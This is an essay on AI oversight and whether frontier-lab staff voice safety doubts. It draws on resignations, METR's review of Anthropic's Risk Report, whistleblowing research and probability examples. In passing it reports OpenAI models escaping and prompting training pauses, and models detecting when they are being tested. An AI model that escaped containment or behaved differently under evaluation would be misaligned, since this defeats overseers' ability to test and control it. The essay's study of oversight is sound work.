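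Evan Hubinger took a bigger risk in September, when he publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the rest of his reply, in which he agreed with Coxon and defended Anthropic's efforts, but admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one.

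Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, so this was a pessimistic assessment of his own field. He gave it as his own opinion, and a legislator could read it the same day, whereas officers of the SD, the Nazi security service, could report lost faith in Hitler only as somebody else's opinion.

Critics think Anthropic and OpenAI use such statements to exaggerate the power of their products, in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour large, established companies. If they are right, talk of extinction may be good for business. This could explain why a company tolerates it more readily than doubt about next month's launch, which costs the company money.

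Coxon thinks the bias runs the other way. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately." Axios reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and also found them increasingly worried. If Coxon is right, public statements understate what staff believe, even at a company whose safety leaders speak as bluntly as Hubinger.

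An estimate about the next decade does little to help a board member decide whether to approve a particular model. She needs to know which tests the company skipped and what the testers concluded from the tests it ran.

### Whether doubt changes decisions

Anthropic can cite a recent delay as evidence that it acts on its fears. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses in August and September had both followed escapes by its models.

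In December the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and one company's delay does not stop its rivals.

The estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive, which is only one way to judge the delay. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer to train even if the industry as a whole hardly slows down. The harder problem for oversight is working out whose doubt led to the decision. It would show that pessimistic assessments reach the company's leadership only if testers persuaded Amodei, and he may have reached the view himself.

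Amodei had already defended Anthropic's record in October, in reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

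Amodei replied by listing decisions that had lost the company money or political goodwill, including supporting California's SB 53, filtering biological questions strictly and delaying its Mythos model. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list, and argued that a responsible company has much more influence on the rest of the industry if it is at the frontier. He defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

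The change to the safety rules matters most to an employee with doubts. If a company has committed to stop when assurance is lacking, a tester who says "we don't know enough yet" gives it a reason to stop. Under a flexible policy, she has to persuade executives who are also thinking about competitors. Flexibility may still lead to better decisions, because rigid rules written years earlier can require pointless delays, but it gives her less to cite when she disagrees with the executives.

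### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

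He left Anthropic after only four months. Staff have to stay for six before any of their equity vests, so he had none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but the theory that safety warnings are advertising fits his case poorly.

Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic suppresses doubt. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that oversight was becoming technically difficult because models now detect when someone is testing them.

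Hubinger's reply shows that a senior colleague could agree with Coxon in public and still defend the company. But it was an employee's opinion, and Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier is closer to an official answer. Coxon had anticipated that argument, telling Axios that colleagues sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing ahead.

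David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, around the time OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

Robinson's complaint concerns the flow of information more directly than Coxon's does, because regulators and the public learn about OpenAI's models largely from the reports Robinson's team wrote. Someone in that job sees which findings remain after editing. But "broken" describes a whole culture and does not identify a removed warning or a skipped test. OpenAI's reply is similarly general. The company had paused some of its training twice by then, which shows that it slows down after an escape but does not show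 that it listens beforehand.

Both could criticise their former employers partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had given up their non-disparagement clauses in 2024.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

In November 2026 Axios reported on doubts inside AI companies about releasing models, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources. The pacing letter leaves out this narrower kind of doubt.

Some employees who spoke to reporters anonymously probably feared retaliation for their pessimism, but there are other reasons to stay anonymous. AI companies forbid most staff to discuss confidential work with reporters, so even an employee who only praised a launch would have needed anonymity to describe it. A source may also want to protect colleagues, or to influence an internal argument without being seen to do so.

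With two dozen sources, the doubts are unlikely to be one person's grievance. But two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the industry's staff, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a journalist, so their number doesn't show how widespread the doubts were. Several of them may also have heard about the same meeting from the same colleague. Outsiders who don't know the sources' jobs can't tell a tester who saw the results from someone who only heard about them.

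Still, more than a thousand people signed the pacing letter, which warned about the industry's future, while people who doubted particular releases spoke anonymously. Fear of punishment and ordinary confidentiality rules would each produce that pattern. Either way, an overseer can't call an unnamed source to testify or ask to see the test results.

### What METR saw and the public did not

An outside evaluator can get round some of this by reading what staff write for each other. Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that in the 186-page document the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous chemistry and biology, which it had not noticed earlier. These disclosures suggest that it was not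 determined to hide bad news.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most remaining misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

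The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with the overall rating, so a reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion as METR for partly the wrong reason. This difference will matter more with each new model, because much will depend on monitoring once models are no longer too limited to cause harm.

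METR described the review as relatively lightweight. Its staff worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not catch anything the company had missed or left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. By letting an unflattering review appear in full, Anthropic showed that it could tolerate pessimism from an outsider, at least when the outsider agreed that the risk was low.

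On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms that give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. METR could at least tell readers that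 Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

The same project uncovered a small, well-documented case in which doubt expressed in a private document was missing from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. In the public report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

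Neither version is false, and there is no sign that anyone was afraid to write the franker one, but the sentence the public read left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

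### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He admits that he ignored warnings about his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. People who persuade themselves in this way have no doubts left to report, even if it would be safe to voice them.

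Bengio also has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI with more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. He wrote that it and similar organisations lack "people like you". He concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

People who leave can tell overseers things their managers would rather they didn't. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced more quietly that he would join METR. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly through luck. An evaluator who has worked on a company's safety team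 must still keep its secrets, but he can ask better questions because he knows which records exist and where a reassuring sentence may conceal a disagreement.

What he knows will soon be out of date, though. When a company trains its next model, the people who left will not see the test results. The two OpenAI employees who warned their executives about unmonitored tests could do so only because they still worked there. METR's review also depended on staff who had put unflattering examples into the internal report. If everyone who might include such examples resigned, METR could find fewer of them, even with a desk and full access. A company could end up with safety staff as hopeful as Reinhard Gehlen without punishing anyone, because the less hopeful staff had left.

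Employees who stay are useful to overseers only if they say what they think. Bengio quotes Coxon's description, in Time, of an atmosphere close to resignation, in which staff accept that the race is happening, "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as they can. Executives and evaluators learn little from these worried employees. Their silence may have nothing to do with fear, so better protection from retaliation would not necessarily make them speak.

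Bengio's advice would therefore help oversight most if only a minority followed it. A few former insiders at METR, in government or in the press could teach outsiders a great deal. But if all the worried staff left, evaluators would lose the colleagues who can tell them which files to open, and executives would set release dates surrounded by people who saw no reason to wait.

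## What the cases share, where they differ, and what silence tells an overseer

An overseer who hears no objections to a release can't tell from the silence alone whether the staff have no doubts or have decided not to voice them. The history of punished doubt can help her only where the cases are alike. The table compares four cases in which people faced a penalty for what they said. It leaves out Heinz Guderian, the two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives, and the Anthropic staff who published gloomy forecasts, because there is no record that anyone charged or disciplined them for what they said.

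| | Civilians before the People's Court | Oskar Kusch | OpenAI's exit agreement, until May 2024 | OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as an offence | Saying "publicly" that Germany would lose | Contempt for Hitler and loss of faith in victory | Criticising the company or mentioning the agreement | Mishandling sensitive information, says OpenAI; the three call this a pretext |
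| How vague the rule was | Very: judges decided what was public and how serious | The same decree; a submarine's crew counted as the public | Clear, but extremely broad | OpenAI says clear; the three say some rules were still changing |
| Who judged | Political judges, with no appeal | A naval judge and two officers | The company, at least at first | The company |
| How words were discovered | Acquaintances reported them | A subordinate reported them | Former staff would have had to speak openly | A leak inquiry that asked to see personal phones |
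| Penalty | Prison or death | Death | Possible loss of vested equity; OpenAI says it never took any | Loss of a job |
| Freedom to leave | Almost none in wartime | None | Complete, but the terms followed people out | Complete |
| Press and courts | None that were independent | None that were independent | Available, but speaking put the equity at risk | Both available |

### Likenesses that hold up and likenesses that don't

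The cases are most alike in people's uncertainty about what they could safely say. People who have to guess where the limit is, and could be severely punished for guessing wrong, hold back much more than people who know it. Rostock officials could not have worked out from the decree which remarks would get them killed, and Kusch spoke the way his former captains had allowed. If the three OpenAI researchers are right about the changing rules, which OpenAI disputes, their colleagues also have to guess.

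In all four cases, the institution that the words could embarrass also made the first decision about them. This is a weak criticism of OpenAI, because every employer investigates its own staff. But it means colleagues never get a neutral finding that the dismissed person broke a rule.

Other similarities are superficial. Accuracy was no defence before Freisler because Nazi judges didn't care whether a forecast was right. It is no defence against a charge of leaking either, but there the accuracy of the information is the reason a company protects it. OpenAI's stated complaint against the three researchers was about how information was shared, so it would apply equally to researchers who were optimistic.

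The differences in punishment and freedom affect where information gets lost. Korselt was dead within days of his trial, while the three researchers could publish their side and find support in Congress. Outsiders therefore learned much about OpenAI because of the dismissals, even if its executives will hear less from now on. Nazi Germany had no outside overseers who could have learned in the same way.

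The AI company cases are milder than the Nazi prosecutions but in one way more serious for oversight, because firing a safety tester, or frightening her colleagues, can remove information that nobody else in the company has. A dressmaker like Elfriede Scholz had no part in running the war.

Even a small penalty might be enough to keep a tester quiet. If she voices a doubt, she bears the whole penalty herself, while the benefit goes to the company and the public. Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of silence in places where nobody risks prison.

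### Telling the boss what he already thinks

The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that staff can have a reason to agree with their boss even if he sincerely wants the truth. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value of a design parameter. He has a rough idea and pays an employee to investigate more carefully. If nobody will ever find out the right answer, he can check her work only by comparing it with his own rough idea, so he rewards her when the two are close. She then does better by finding out what he thinks than by investigating, and she shades her report towards his view.

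Suppose a chief executive thinks a model is 90 percent ready, but a tester's evidence suggests 60. The tester might report 75, which is wrong but makes her look competent. The distortion comes from an ordinary attempt to reward good work, not from a threat.

This is a theory that Prendergast did not test on a real firm. It also applies best where the truth never comes out. A flaw in a released AI model may well come out, but by then the tester's report will already have influenced the release. A post on Overcoming Bias raises a good objection. In Prendergast's theory, a boss should hide his opinion until the reports are in, but real bosses with yes men usually announce theirs. The post suggests they do this because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. An executive who publishes a launch date before the tests are finished has likewise announced his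 opinion.

Other economists think the problem may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can make a worker both investigate hard and report honestly. This result is also theoretical, but it suggests that yes men are partly a product of how a company pays and promotes people, which the company could change.

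Such a contract is easier to picture for a project that may fail. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager who works on a project, privately learns how likely it is to succeed, and decides what to tell the company, which can cancel it. Under the best contract, a manager who gives early warning of failure earns less than one whose project succeeds but more than one whose project fails without warning.

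For example, suppose the manager gets $100,000 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. If he also gets $40,000 for a warning that leads to cancellation, he gains by warning whenever he thinks the chance of success is below 40 percent. If he gets nothing for a warning, he gains by keeping quiet whenever he thinks the project has any chance of success. If he would lose his job for warning, he keeps quiet even about a project he knows is hopeless.

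Levitt and Snyder also found a drawback to acting on warnings. Once the company cancels a project, nobody learns how it would have turned out, so the company can't tell an unlucky manager from a lazy one who wants the $40,000. They conclude that the company should promise in advance to let some projects continue even though it expects them to lose money. This advice suits a dangerous AI model poorly, because the losses may fall on people outside the company. The conflict is also milder for a safety tester, who didn't build the model and whose pay needn't depend on its success, than for the engineers who trained it, who often know its weak points best.

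A tester may also hold back because she wants people to keep listening to her. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but worries about looking biased. If she worries enough, her advice conveys nothing. A safety researcher with a reputation for opposing every launch has this problem. She might keep a moderate doubt to herself to save some credibility for a serious one, and her manager would never know about the moderate one.

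### Hidden opinions

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions surprise people who have good reason to expect them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed.

Kuran's answer is "preference falsification", publicly supporting something one privately opposes. In his model, a person choosing a public position weighs the rewards and punishments it will bring from others against the discomfort of being dishonest. Joining the opposition becomes more attractive as more people join, so each person has a threshold of visible opposition at which he will join too.

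The same thing can happen in a group of five reviewers who all doubt a model. Suppose two of them will each speak only if at least one other person has, and the remaining three need two, three and four others to have spoken. Nobody starts, so the overseer hears no objections. If one of the first two is replaced by someone who also doubts the model but is willing to speak alone, the other joins her, and the rest follow one by one until all five have objected. The group doubts the model just as much in both cases, but an overseer might take the silence as a sign that the review is going well, or wonder after the sudden objections what had changed in the model.

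Kuran built the model to explain revolutions that had already happened, and it is hard to disprove because no one can observe hidden opposition until people express it. He also assumes that one citizen has a negligible influence on the outcome. A tester with evidence about a particular model may be able to change a release by herself, which would give her a reason to speak that Kuran's citizens lack.

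Later researchers have looked for falsification directly. Jiang and Yang (2015), in *Lying or Believing?*, used a national survey that was under way in September 2006 when the Chinese leadership dismissed Shanghai's popular party secretary for corruption. Interviewers had already spoken to 119 people in the city and spoke to another 281 afterwards. Those interviewed after the purge were much more likely to agree with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong," but on less sensitive questions they were unhappier and more cynical about the legal system. The gap was widest among wealthy and highly educated people, frequent internet users and state employees, who had access to other news and something to lose.

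The two researchers inferred what people really thought from indirect questions, which is a big step, and purges are unusual. *In Search of Self-Censorship* describes the evidence for preference falsification under authoritarian governments as limited, though the idea is influential.

There is better evidence that mild pressure distorts what people say. Luca Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran an experiment with students at two Californian universities. As Orlando describes it in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, students rated their agreement with sensitive statements from 0 to 10. Some were guaranteed anonymity, while others understood that fellow students might see their answers. The public answers moved towards the views students thought acceptable and were 30 to 50 percent less informative than the private ones. Even a listener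 who knows exactly how people shade their answers can't recover the lost information.

Most listeners don't realize how much social pressure shapes what people say in public. When Braghieri had other students guess what their peers believed, they tended to take the public answers at face value unless he drew attention to the pressure. These findings concern political attitudes, such as views on statues, and a test result is harder to distort. But these students risked only disapproval, and people who face harsher penalties may distort more.

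### The hospital units that reported more errors

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital teams is the best-known evidence that a good record can be a bad sign. She expected well-led units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* reports that she instead found higher rates of detected errors where staff thought better of their nurse manager, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across eight units in two hospitals.

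Trained investigators counted the errors over six months by reading charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 actual or potential drug injuries per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson measured leadership with a survey that 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned. Another researcher, who had seen neither set of figures, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

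Edmondson concluded that the better units were probably more willing to report errors. Good coaching by the nurse manager correlated strongly (0.79) with errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was much weaker and not statistically significant (0.31). This difference supports her conclusion, because if the better units had simply made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too.

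With only eight units, though, a change in one unit's rank can shift the correlation a lot. Edmondson also stressed that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. Her data show that the number of reported errors is a poor guide to safety when willingness to report varies, but for these reasons they can't show that open units were safer.

A newer experiment measured that willingness by manipulating it. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) asked 2,245 workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh by phone whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey system recorded a certain share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. The researchers call this "hard garbling". A supervisor who got hold of the data still couldn't tell whether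 a worker had accused him or the system had recorded the complaint automatically.

As a result, reports of threats rose by 45 percent, of sexual harassment by 271 percent and of physical harassment by 290 percent. Neither chatting with workers to build trust nor leaving out the names of their teams made a significant difference, so the workers apparently wanted real deniability.

The trick still lets an employer estimate the true rate. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they doubt a model's safety, and the system changes 20 of the answers to "yes" at random. If the final count of "yes" answers is 28, about 8 of the other 80 employees answered "yes" themselves, so roughly 10 percent of staff have doubts. But an AI company's safety team may have only a handful of people, too few to distinguish real doubt from the random answers.

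In the garbled surveys, 7.7 percent of workers reported sexual harassment, compared with 1.8 percent of those asked directly. Direct questions therefore uncovered only about a quarter of the harassment workers would report with better protection. Doubt about an AI model is much less painful to report than harassment, and a software engineer is much harder to intimidate than a Bangladeshi garment worker. But the experiment shows that an employer who relies on direct questions can miss most of what workers have to say.

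### Five silent reviewers

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and five reviewers examine it independently. Each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of doubting the model if the flaw exists and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If none of them says anything, how likely is the flaw?

In a company where everyone who has a doubt voices it, silence from all five reviewers is very strong evidence that the model is sound. If the flaw exists, each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of staying silent, so all five stay silent with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If the flaw doesn't exist, that probability is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Multiplying these by the initial chances of 20 and 80 percent gives 0.000064 for "flaw and silence" and 0.472 for "no flaw and silence". The silence therefore lowers the probability of a flaw from 20 percent to about 1 in 7,400.

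Now suppose that people voice only one doubt in ten. A reviewer then speaks up with probability 8 percent if the flaw exists and 1 percent if it doesn't. The probability that all five stay silent is 0.92⁵, or 0.66, if the flaw exists and 0.99⁵, or 0.95, if it doesn't. These are so close that the overseer learns very little from silence, and the probability of a flaw falls only to 14.8 percent.

If *v* is the share of doubts that people voice, the general formula is

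P(flaw | silence) = 0.2(1 − 0.8*v*)⁵ ÷ [0.2(1 − 0.8*v*)⁵ + 0.8(1 − 0.1*v*)⁵].

| Share of doubts voiced | Probability of a flaw after five silences |
|---|---|
| All | about 1 in 7,400 |
| Nine in ten | about 1 in 1,450 |
| Half | 2.5% |
| A quarter | 8.5% |
| One in ten | 14.8% |
| None | 20% |

The first doubts to go unspoken raise the risk the most proportionally. If one doubt in ten goes unspoken, the remaining risk is five times as high as in a completely open company. If only a quarter of doubts are spoken, roughly the rate at which direct questions worked in the garment factories, the risk is more than 600 times as high as in the open company.

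A voiced doubt is equally strong evidence of a flaw whether reviewers voice all their doubts or only a tenth of them. In both cases, a reviewer of a flawed model is eight times as likely to object as a reviewer of a sound one (80 percent against 10 if they voice every doubt, 8 percent against 1 if they voice a tenth). Taken alone, one reviewer's objection raises the probability of a flaw from 20 percent to 67 percent.

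How an overseer should interpret one objector and four silent colleagues depends on how freely people at the company voice doubts. If everyone speaks freely, the silence counts as disagreement with her, and the probability of a flaw is about 0.5 percent. If people voice only one doubt in ten, the silence is almost no evidence against her, and the probability is 60 percent. An executive who dismisses a lone objector because nobody else has backed her is assuming that colleagues who shared her doubt would have said so.

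### When the assumptions fail

The overseer rarely knows what share of doubts people voice. If she thinks the company is probably open but sees a 10 percent chance that people there voice only one doubt in ten, five silences leave a 2.6 percent probability of a flaw. Even a modest suspicion that people are afraid to speak removes most of the reassurance. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the probability of a flaw is 9.7 percent.

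Real overseers may be too trusting of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which people could disclose or withhold private information. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not sceptical enough when they were told nothing.

The assumption that reviewers are independent is the most likely to fail, because five reviewers who have all read the same test summary may share the same mistake. If they always reach the same view, they count as one reviewer, and even in a fully open company there is still a 5.3 percent chance of a flaw when they stay silent. Giving them different evidence would reduce that chance in a way that adding more reviewers wouldn't.

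Reviewers may also wait for one another, as in the example with thresholds. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models how potential victims decide whether to report a crime. When the punishment for conviction is heavy, each victim wants to report only if others do, and their reports can become almost worthless as evidence. One of the paper's remedies is to reduce the punishment. By analogy, a tester might speak more easily if her doubt led to a two-week delay than if it could end her manager's career.

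The example also assumes that fear is equally strong whether or not the flaw exists. If fear is stronger when something is really wrong, voiced doubts lose their value as evidence too. Suppose reviewers voice 5 percent of their doubts about a flawed model, because the managers know about the flaw and pressure them, but 40 percent of their doubts about a sound one. Then the chance that a reviewer speaks up is 4 percent in either case, and the overseer learns nothing from speech or silence. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with harassment, and that reporting may be most suppressed where the abuse is worst. The opposite could also happen. A tester who has watched a model help with a pathogen is surely more likely to risk her job than one who has a vague worry about the schedule, and in that case the example understates how informative silence is.

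The reviewers might also say nothing because they have no doubts. In Bénabou's *Groupthink*, people who would rather not think about bad news interpret the evidence to suit themselves, and this habit spreads when it makes everyone worse off. If wishful thinking cut each reviewer's chance of noticing the flaw from 80 percent to 20 percent, the probability of a flaw would still be 12.2 percent after five honest reviewers said nothing. That is nearly as bad as in the fearful company, and legal protection, anonymous channels and garbled surveys would not help.

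### The case for limiting what staff may say

Companies have good reasons not to want every doubt in the open, most commonly the risk of false alarms. In the worked example, if everyone speaks freely, at least one person raises a doubt about a sound model 41 percent of the time. A company that stopped for every doubt would hold up about two in five of its sound releases, and its staff would soon learn to ignore warnings.

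But more speech is the remedy for false alarms, because it lets a company wait for a second objection without missing many flawed models. Suppose the company stops only when at least two of the five reviewers object. If everyone speaks freely, it now holds up 8 percent of its sound models and still catches more than 99 percent of the flawed ones. If people voice only one doubt in ten, the same rule catches 5 percent of the flawed ones. An employer who waited for a second report of sexual harassment in the garment factories would also have missed most cases, because on teams where at least one worker reported it, the chance that a second did was only 8 percent.

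Protecting trade secrets is a stronger argument for secrecy. Secrecy keeps a model's design from rivals and can also help testers inside the company. If leaks are frequent, executives will show sensitive results to fewer people and may cut off the safety team. A company that can trust its staff with secrets can let more of them look for flaws.

Pessimism can also bring about the failure it predicts, as when soldiers desert because they expect to lose. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. An engineer who is sure the team will miss its deadline may stop working weekends, and the team then misses it. A leader who asks people to keep such thoughts to themselves may therefore be trying to prevent the failure rather than hide the truth.

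This argument applies only to the extent that belief can change the outcome. A team's confidence affects when it finishes, but not whether the finished model will deceive its users or break out of a test environment, just as German confidence could not produce petrol. The argument therefore applies least to the doubts that matter most for safety. Some cases are borderline. A published warning about a weakness in a model's safeguards, for example, may attract the attacks it warns about. That is a reason to choose the audience carefully while still telling the people who can fix the weakness.

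### Protecting secrets without deterring assessments

Rules can largely protect secrets and still let staff voice doubts if they restrict details and audiences but not conclusions. "I don't think this model is ready, because we haven't run the containment test" reveals almost nothing a competitor could use. A company could let its staff give that kind of verdict to any director, regulator or accredited evaluator, while still forbidding them to describe how the model works. It could also name people who may hear the details, such as an evaluator who works inside the company under a duty of confidentiality.

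The hard cases are when the secret itself is the problem, such as a new design that makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor. A researcher worried about the design needs to be able to talk to someone who is cleared to know about it and doesn't report to the executive who wants to launch. If the company has no such person, its secrecy rule suppresses the researcher's assessment, whatever the company intended.

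Staff also need a way to find out in advance what they may say. A company could answer such questions in writing within a few days and promise not to punish anyone who followed the answer. It would lose some flexibility, and officials would occasionally approve something they shouldn't have. But cautious employees would no longer have to hold back things they are allowed to say because they don't know where the limit is.

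Companies usually take too little care to protect anonymity. If the board postpones a launch the day after a tester sends an anonymous message, her manager can guess who sent it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) analyse this problem in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* as a game in which a wrongdoer can threaten a potential informant. If an overseer responds too directly to what she hears, the wrongdoer learns enough to target his threats. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, shows that such overseers end up shutting down communication altogether. The two economists recommend making the link between complaints and action less obvious, and getting people to complain before stepping up enforcement.

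An AI company's board might, for example, order extra tests on randomly chosen releases, including ones that nobody has questioned. A manager who received such an order couldn't infer that someone on his team had talked. The tests would cause some unnecessary delay, and a board under competitive pressure may find it hard to order a delay that nobody has asked for.

### Quiet companies

Nearly everything the public knows about suppressed doubt in AI companies concerns OpenAI, and most of the rest concerns Anthropic. Much less has come out of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Those companies may have fewer problems, or their staff may be more afraid to mention them.

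The number of complaints can't settle this, because it depends on both how many doubts employees have and what share of them they voice. A company whose staff have 10 serious doubts in a year and voice 80 percent of them produces 8 complaints, and so does one whose staff have 400 and voice 2 percent. The count also depends on press attention, since journalists write more about famous companies and have more sources there. It will be higher where employees have savings and job offers that let them take risks, and where the company hires many worried people.

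Evidence from other industries slightly favours trusting companies with more internal reports. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a company's reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements. Companies with weaker governance tended to use the systems less.

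These are only correlations, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits without either causing the other. Every company in the data had also bought a reporting system from the same supplier, so the sample leaves out companies that didn't want one. And the reports concerned theft, harassment and accounting, where a company can usually establish what happened, while a doubt about a model may stay unresolved for years. Still, the findings count against the assumption that a company with many complaints must be the worst.

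The selection problem is also a danger for policy. If regulators, investors or journalists count complaints against a company, they reward companies that keep their staff quiet. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic know as much as they do partly because those companies dropped their silencing clauses and let outsiders in. Another company could reasonably conclude that it would get better press by doing neither.

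An overseer can learn something by measuring the share of doubts that people voice. To do this, she needs an independent way to find problems the staff should have noticed. Hospitals have done this with drug errors. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an independent review found 1,000 times as many errors as staff had reported, according to *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*. Fear can't explain all of that gap, because nurses miss many errors and consider others too trivial to report.

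An outside evaluator at an AI company could read a sample of test logs, list the problems she found, and check how many of them anyone had raised with management. With the company's agreement, she could also plant a harmless flaw in a test and see who mentioned it. If ten people must have seen the flaw and one reported it, she could estimate how often staff there report the problems they see, and use that estimate to interpret the next unanimous approval. This method covers only the kinds of problem she can find or invent herself, and staff may be more willing to report a planted flaw than one that would delay a real launch.
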